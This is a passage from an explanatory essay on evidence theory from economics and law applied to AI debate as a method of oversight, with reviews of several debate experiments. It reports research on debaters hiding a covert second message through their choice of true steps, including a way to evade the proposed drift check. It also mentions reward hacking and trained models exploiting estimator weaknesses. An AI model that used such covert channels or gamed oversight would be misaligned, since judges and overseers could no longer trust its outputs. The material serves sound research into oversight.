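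Clermont keeps both by arguing that courts work with beliefs rather than probabilities. For him, a degree of belief measures how far the evidence has proved a fact, and part of our belief can remain uncommitted. If the evidence is thin, we might believe to degree 0.4 that Dave was the driver and to degree 0.1 that he wasn't, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. Clermont combines such beliefs with the *MIN rule*, under which our belief that two facts are both true equals the weaker of our beliefs in each. A claim meets the standard whenever each element does, and a chain of inferences is as strong as its weakest step. On this view, the author believes her whole book, and in her preface she only states the odds of a mistake.

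If we read the cyclist's figures as probabilities, the MIN rule gives the highest value the conjunction could have. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are related. The MIN rule gives 0.7, which is correct only if the two elements are always true or false together. Clermont accepts that anyone who bets on the outcome should multiply probabilities. He also accepts that the number of claims in a thousand-claim book is itself evidence of a mistake and should lower the author's belief in the whole.

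These concessions matter for AI debate because completeness and soundness describe how often the judge decides correctly. The MIN rule gives 0.99 for a chain of 100 independent steps that are each 99 percent likely, but a judge who accepted such chains would be wrong roughly 63 percent of the time.

Schwartz and Sober offer a simpler solution in *The Conjunction Problem*. A claimant must prove each element, but doing so need not be enough to win. They say that most jury instructions do not make it enough. The federal instruction that Clermont quotes fits their reading, since it tells jurors to find for the defendant if any element fails but doesn't say that proving each one separately is enough. Under this rule, claims with more elements are harder to prove. For a claim with four independent and equally likely elements to exceed a probability of 0.5, each element must have a probability above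 0.84. That seems right if the aim is to avoid wrong verdicts, because a threshold of 0.5 for the whole claim minimizes expected errors.

Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen have proposed that courts choose the version of events that best explains the evidence. This lets a court judge whole stories, but the result can depend on how the court compares them. The cyclist's story, at 0.49, is more likely than any one of the other three stories but less likely than the three combined.

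A claimant can also look for an argument that doesn't need every step. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence are each 70 percent likely to be right. There is a 34 percent chance that all three are right, but a 78 percent chance that at least two are. Even if the errors were correlated in the worst possible way, two or more would be wrong at most 45 percent of the time, whereas at least one could be wrong 90 percent of the time. A stable decomposition has this advantage, but many legal claims cannot take this form because the law requires every element.

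### Refutations that nobody holds alone

Suppose a landlord says he had only one set of keys made for a flat, but Ann has a set and Ben has another. Each can prove only that a set exists, which the landlord admits, so it takes both of them to refute him.

This can happen because the landlord's claim covers two possibilities, that Ann has the only set of keys or that Ben does. Ben's keys rule out the first and Ann's keys rule out the second. If the landlord had to say who has the set, whichever of them he didn't name could refute him alone. "Believe unless refuted" guards against this because each speaker must claim that one particular state is true.

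*Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) defines refutation for one sender at a time. A sender's evidence refutes a state if he could never hold that evidence in that state, even as part of a larger collection. In the main model, chance determines each sender's evidence independently of the others', so this definition misses no joint refutations. If Ann could hold her evidence in some state and Ben could hold his, both could hold them at once, so their combined evidence doesn't refute that state. Joint refutations become possible if the evidence is correlated, for example if a single set of keys went at random to either Ann or Ben.

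Split evidence also weakens the incentive to speak. Suppose Ann and Ben both want to expose the landlord, but neither knows what the other will do. If only one of them shows their keys, the verdict doesn't change. Both staying silent is therefore an equilibrium, even though each would gain if both came forward, so a judge willing to read everything can still reach the wrong verdict.

Majority claims are especially vulnerable to this failure. Suppose 50 of the supplier's 99 deliveries were late, and a different customer holds each delivery note. If Alice only claims that most deliveries were on time, all 50 customers with late deliveries must come forward to refute her. The claim's tolerance for error helps a judge who checks at random, but it also prevents any single witness from refuting the claim. If Alice must instead list 66 punctual deliveries, at least 17 entries will be false, and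 any one of those customers can refute her, provided that she loses if any entry is false.

### Evidence that arrives by chance

An investigation may find no evidence for a claim even when the claim is true. Banerjee and Chen study senders who all know the state but don't know what evidence the others have found. The senders' evidence is never false, but its absence is hard to interpret.

They give the example of a government that wants to fund a vaccine. Firm A is a start-up whose research may be of low, medium or high quality. Firm B is an established company of medium quality. Both firms know how good firm A is, and the government wants to fund firm A only if its quality is high. Firm A may have a good candidate vaccine, which it can show or hide:

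| Quality of firm A's research | Chance that it has a good candidate |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 |
| Medium | 0.4 |
| High | 0.6 |

A good candidate proves that firm A's quality is not low, but nothing proves that it is high. Suppose the quality is high, both firms report "medium", and firm A hides a good candidate one time in three. Firm A then shows a good candidate with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same probability as an honest firm of medium quality.

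Banerjee and Chen call this a *perfect deception*. Write p(E | s) for the probability that a sender holds the collection of evidence E in state s. Let α(E′ | E) be the probability that he shows E′ when he holds E, where E′ can contain only items from E. His deception makes state s look like state s′ if, for every collection E′,

Σ p(E | s) × α(E′ | E) = p(E′ | s′),

where the sum runs over all collections E that he might hold.

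Their condition, *No Perfect Deceptions*, requires the judge to want the same decision in two states s and s′ whenever nobody in s could ever refute s′ and every sender in s has a perfect deception for s′. Banerjee and Chen prove that a judge who can impose fines can implement an outcome rule in every equilibrium if and only if the rule meets this condition. The government's rule doesn't meet it, because it requires different decisions for medium and high quality.

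Firm A may hide a good candidate even though it wants the grant. Any procedure that works must leave a medium-quality firm with no profitable way to change its behaviour, even when it happens to have a good candidate. A high-quality firm has the same moves available, so if everyone behaves as though the quality were medium, it can't gain by changing its behaviour either. There is therefore an equilibrium in which the high-quality firm loses the grant.

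The reverse lie is easier to deal with. If the quality is medium and everyone reports "high", firm A can show a good candidate at most 40 percent of the time. Firm B can expose the lie with a bet that wins it $1 if firm A shows no good candidate and loses it $1 if firm A shows one. If the quality really were high and firm A showed what it had, firm B would lose 20 cents on average. With medium quality, it gains at least 20 cents on average. The government can therefore infer from firm B's willingness to bet that the report is false.

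Banerjee and Chen compare this to a deck of cards with one black card missing. Someone who knows about the missing card can offer to pay a dollar if the next card is black and collect 99 cents if it is red. On average, this bet loses money with a full deck but makes money with the incomplete deck, so the offer is credible even if nobody can inspect the deck.

A medium-quality firm can also imitate a low-quality one perfectly by hiding every good candidate. This does no harm, because "low" is refutable. Firm A can disprove "low" 40 percent of the time, and the government can reward the firm for doing so.

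In the earlier model with known evidence, it was enough for some sender's evidence to differ between two states. When evidence is uncertain, a difference in probabilities is not enough, because a sender can imitate a lower probability but not a higher one. Normality must also be stronger, requiring that a sender can submit his whole collection, because two collections may prove the same thing but occur with different frequencies. For example, a laboratory notebook that any firm might own proves nothing by itself, but how often it comes with a good candidate could reveal the quality of the research.

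The government could solve its problem with a proof that only a high-quality firm can have, even if such a firm has it just 10 percent of the time. The false report of "medium" would then be refutable. More evidence of the old kind wouldn't help, because even with 1,000 candidates, firm A could hide each good one with probability 1/3 and look exactly like a medium-quality firm. If the government could pick candidates from the laboratory itself, about 100 would be enough to tell a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.4. The judge in the 2023 debate protocol has this advantage because she collects the human answers herself, so no debater can withhold any.

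### A right verdict with a second message

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can use her choice of true steps to pass on other information. Suppose eight deliveries were late and Alice has to show that at least one was. Any of the eight delivery notes proves her claim. If she has agreed on a code with someone who will read the record, her choice of note can give that reader three bits of information on any subject.

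Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a general model of this problem. A debater has a *task objective* Φ, such as winning the debate, and a *latent objective* Ψ, which is some other effect of what she says. She maximizes

Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight she gives to the latent objective, but considers only strategies that keep her average task performance above some level γ. In one of their examples, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She does so with true evidence, but selects the evidence that suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

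Disclosure is measured by how many bits of uncertainty about a hidden fact the judge's view of the debate removes. It can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a program checks random entries in a long list until it finds a marked one, and one half of the list contains three times as many marked entries as the other. Every answer is correct, and the search takes equally long on average whichever half has more. But the entry it returns comes from the fuller half three times out of four. If each half was equally likely to be the fuller one, the answer reveals about 0.19 bits about which half is fuller. A program that already has this information can reveal more of it by searching the fuller half more often.

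Holland and colleagues' main results concern the 2023 protocol for random human answers, in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob may object. Alice raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and lowers them by Δ if it is false. Let K be the program's Lipschitz constant and d = 150K, rounded up. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest Bob will almost never object successfully, and Alice's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the program returns "yes".

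The disclosure over T steps is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about the hidden fact in bits. This result assumes that the probabilities at the individual steps are not too close to 0 or 1. Halving the bias therefore cuts the disclosure to a quarter, but a longer debate can make up for it.

With K = 1, Alice can shift her probabilities by up to 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.76 million steps. After 1,000 steps, it is less than 0.0002. This channel is slow. A debater who can choose freely among true examples can convey far more in a single step. The theorem still matters because it applies to a protocol that leaves Alice very little freedom at each step.

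As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to *drift*, the claim that Alice's probabilities over the last W steps lean in one direction, even if none is far enough off to challenge separately. The judge then collects new human answers for all W steps and rejects Alice's claim if the average deviation is at least 1/(4d√W). If Alice's bias is 1/(d√W) or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150. If her claim is true and she reports without bias, she still wins with probability at least 3/5.

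To catch a bias of 1/(16d), W must be 256. With K = 1, the judge would then need about 11 billion human answers, compared with about 20 million for an objection to a single step. Alice can also avoid the check by raising the odd-numbered probabilities and lowering the even-numbered ones if the hidden fact is true, and doing the opposite if it is false. The deviations cancel out on average, but anyone who knows the pattern can still tell whether the fact is true. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and doesn't make the record confidential.

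Economists have studied selective disclosure mainly because it can leave the judge with the wrong answer to her question. Grossman's buyer avoids this by being suspicious, and a seller's choice of evidence can even help a buyer, as it did when the seller showed attributes in a fixed order. In Holland and colleagues' model, the judge already has the right answer to her question, so being suspicious about that answer doesn't protect her from the second message.

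Their measure of disclosure also differs from the economists' concern with deception. Suppose a debater always hints at neglected maintenance, whether or not there was any. Her hints disclose zero bits about the truth because they don't depend on it, but they could mislead a trusting judge. A judge who knew about her habit would ignore them. An alternative objective that Holland and colleagues mention, in which the debater tries to move the judge towards a particular belief, would cover this case.

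A rule can sometimes remove the choice. If Alice had to name the earliest of the eight late deliveries, Bob could refute a wrong answer by showing an earlier one. But finding the earliest example may take much more work than finding any example, and the evidence about a bridge has no such natural order.

### The conditions side by side

The table lists normality and stability with the other conditions a judge needs to combine evidence or keep a debate on its question.

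| Condition | What it lets one combine | Whose limit it concerns | What breaks it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normality | One sender's separate proofs | The sender's, on what he can show | Too little time, or a proof that uses up the evidence | Room for more evidence, or a challenge before the sender chooses |
| Stability | A few checks into a judgment of the whole | The judge's, on what she can check | A conclusion that needs every part | Overlapping evidence, or an opponent who can find the error |
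| A high probability for the whole claim | Uncertain steps | The judge's, on how sure she can be of each step | Many necessary steps with separate risks of error | A standard for the whole claim, or stronger proof of each step |
| One sender who can refute a false claim | Facts that different senders hold | Each sender's, on what he can prove alone | A claim that covers several possibilities | Making the claimant name one possibility |
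| No Perfect Deceptions | Evidence that arrives by chance | The judge's, on seeing what senders hide | Hiding evidence at just the right rate | A proof that exists only in the true state, even rarely, or samples that the judge draws |
| Little choice among true steps | A right verdict with a record that conveys nothing else | The judge's, on controlling what debaters choose to say | Many true arguments for the same conclusion | A fixed rule of selection, or a drift check against steady bias |

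## Experiments on limited evidence

Experimenters have rarely set out to test normality or stability. In several experiments, though, we can work out what each sender could prove and what limited him, then compare the judges' decisions with the theory.

### One card out of two

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), 540 students at the University of Nottingham played a card game. In each round, a sender received two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told a judge what they were. He could lie about both. The hand was good if the numbers added up to at least 11. The judge earned 50 pence if she accepted a good hand or rejected a bad one, while the sender earned 50 pence whenever she accepted. Some groups played with a threshold of 9 instead, which made most hands good. Everyone played 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each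 time.

In the three versions of the game, the judge saw no card, picked one card to look at after hearing the sender's claim, or saw one card that the sender picked.

A card is hard evidence because the sender cannot fake it. But when the sender chooses which card to show, the evidence is not normal, because a sender holding an 8 and a 5 can prove he has either one but not both.

In papers from 2004 and 2006, Glazer and Rubinstein had shown that the judge can do equally well whoever picks the card. With a threshold of 11, she does best in equilibrium by accepting every hand that contains a 7 or higher. She is then wrong on 15 of the 81 possible hands, accepting 12 bad ones, such as an 8 and a 2, and rejecting three good ones (two sixes and the two ways of holding a 5 and a 6). This makes her right 81 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent if she sees no card, when the best she can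 do in equilibrium is reject every hand.

| Threshold | Card the judge sees | Right decisions in her best equilibrium | Right decisions observed | Senders who told the truth about good hands | Senders who told the truth about bad hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | 56% | 52% | 81% | 12% |
| 11 | One she picks | 81% | 78% | 92% | 19% |
| 11 | One the sender picks | 81% | 77% | 85% | 20% |
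| 9 | None | 66% | 64% | 78% | 16% |
| 9 | One she picks | 89% | 87% | 89% | 19% |
| 9 | One the sender picks | 89% | 83% | 87% | 23% |

Seeing one card raised the judges' accuracy by 19 to 26 percentage points, but it did little to make senders honest. In every version, more than three quarters of senders with bad hands lied. Judges gained mainly from the card itself, and who picked it made no significant difference to their accuracy.

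The averages come close to the theory, but the players' behaviour fits it less well. With a threshold of 11, senders who could pick a card showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. Judges who could pick checked the higher of the two claims only 65 percent of the time, as if auditing at random. When the sender claimed a good hand, these judges caught a lie 30 percent of the time and then nearly always rejected the hand. If the card matched the claim, they were often too lenient. The two groups of judges were similarly accurate but made different mistakes. The rule "accept if there is a 7 or higher" predicted 83 percent of decisions when senders picked the card and 75 percent when judges did.

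Burdea and colleagues compared showing one card with showing none, so they measured how much evidence helps but not how much is lost by limiting it to one card. To measure that loss, they would have needed a version in which the sender could show both cards. The evidence would then be normal, and in theory the judge would never be wrong, because a sender with a good hand would prove it and she could reject everyone else. Real players might do worse. In earlier laboratory studies that Burdea and colleagues review, senders disclosed less than unravelling predicts, though practice and feedback helped, and judges were not suspicious enough about what senders left out.

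An opponent who knew both cards could also make up for the limit by telling the judge which one to check, as Bob did with the delivery notes, but the Nottingham game had no such player.

### Quotations that the judge can trust

AI researchers have studied a similar limit by letting debaters read a story that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people debated difficult comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they came from the story. The judge decided when to end the debate and lost a small part of her score for each extra round.

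In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Their debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly.

Both teams compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. The adviser had twice as much space per turn as a debater. The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI debaters can do.

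| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Right answers with consultancy | Right answers with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |

Without any help, the people in the second experiment were right 60 percent of the time and the language model 48 percent.

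A checked quotation can be read as hard evidence, since a debater can produce it only if the story contains those words. This is an interpretation, since the experimenters describe their design as a gap in information between experts and judges. On this reading, both debaters hold the same evidence, which is every passage in the story. A quotation proves that the words are there, but not what they mean or that no other passage contradicts them. A debater would have to quote the whole story to prove that a character never lied, but the opponent could refute the claim by quoting one lie.

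The length limit may then violate normality. A debater with unlimited space could quote the whole story, which would prove everything that any selection of passages could. In 250 characters, he could quote less than 1 percent of an average story in the 2023 experiment. If his case depended on two long passages, he could prove that either was in the story, but not both in the same turn. The limit could well have mattered, because Michael and colleagues chose questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

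Even so, lack of space was probably not the main problem. The two human debaters together quoted an average of only 362 of the 500 characters they were allowed in each round, and the judge could always ask for another round. In 46 percent of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25 percent the judge had stopped after one round. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges' wrong verdicts in debates most often resulted from a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. Unlike the sender in the economists' models, these debaters often did not know which evidence was their best.

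The limit may also have done little harm because the debaters could refute each other. Human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average, compared with 3.5 percent for two human debaters together, yet judges did worse with consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible if an informed opponent doesn't refute it, so debaters needed fewer quotations to support their claims. Kovařík and Carey's model relies on the same idea.

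### Changing the rules of evidence

Khan and colleagues also tested debate without checked quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Accuracy was higher when they could only quote than when they could both quote and argue.

Economic theory would lead us to expect quotations to help, but the harm from arguments is more surprising. In Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about five aspects, letting the debaters make claims would have removed every error. This is probably because their judge follows a fixed rule and rejects any claim that the opponent refutes. Claims can do more harm than good if the judge doesn't hold debaters accountable for them, and the language models that judged these debates sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not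 to.

When Khan and colleagues asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer ones won more often. Length therefore persuades a model judge, but this result doesn't show whether it leads to better verdicts. When they extended debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo judged no more accurately, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse after the second round. More rounds should have helped if debaters had mainly lacked space for quotations, but each round also added argument, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A clean test would change only the number of characters that debaters may quote. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

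Later work has mostly turned to questions where the debaters have no hidden text to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) kept the checked quotations for its reading tasks but added subjects such as mathematics and coding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in those subjects.

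In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues gave a model judge a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's proposed answer. A critic then said whether the answer was right. Nobody certified the critic's claims, so verification was limited by whether the judge could and did check them against the problem, for example by working through an input on which the program supposedly failed.

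Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an objection the judge could check helped more than a longer exchange.

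In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) went further and gave judges no source text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of about 100 words. Human judges chose the right answer 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Their accuracy did not improve with a single consultant. The experiments involved 507 people, only some of whom judged individual debates.

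The economic theory predicts that a judge learns nothing from speakers who want opposite verdicts and can't prove anything. The judges in this experiment did learn something, perhaps because they could compare the arguments with what they already knew. The debaters' earlier training to be truthful may also have helped, since it could make them less convincing when they had to defend a false answer. Accuracy rose only modestly, from below 50 percent to slightly above it. It started that low because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

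### Debates that split a claim

In all these experiments, the judge read the whole debate, or everything the senders showed her. In a debate over a decomposition tree, she would answer only one leaf. Khan and colleagues note that their design differs from Irving and colleagues' original proposal in this way. None of the experiments varied how claims were split, so the accuracy figures above are not evidence for or against stability.

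The physics debates that exposed obfuscated arguments did split claims, but they took place in 2019, years before anyone had defined stability. More recent training experiments use a few rounds of criticism instead of a tree. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticizes it and Alice replies, in turns of at most 150 words. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training through debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 training method for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

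At least one study has tested prover-estimator debate directly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards it earns. The models did not learn the theory's recommended strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no information.

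This is a problem for the protocol, which relies on training to find a good estimator. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in equilibrium even though ordinary training doesn't lead the players to that equilibrium. Their result concerns what models learn, and models might fail to learn good play whether or not the splits are stable.

A test of stability itself would have to keep the claim, the facts and the judge the same and change only the split. In the delivery dispute, an experimenter could require Alice to list either 66 punctual deliveries or 50, and compare how often a random check exposes a false list of each length. No such comparison of stable and unstable splits appears to have been published by October 2026.
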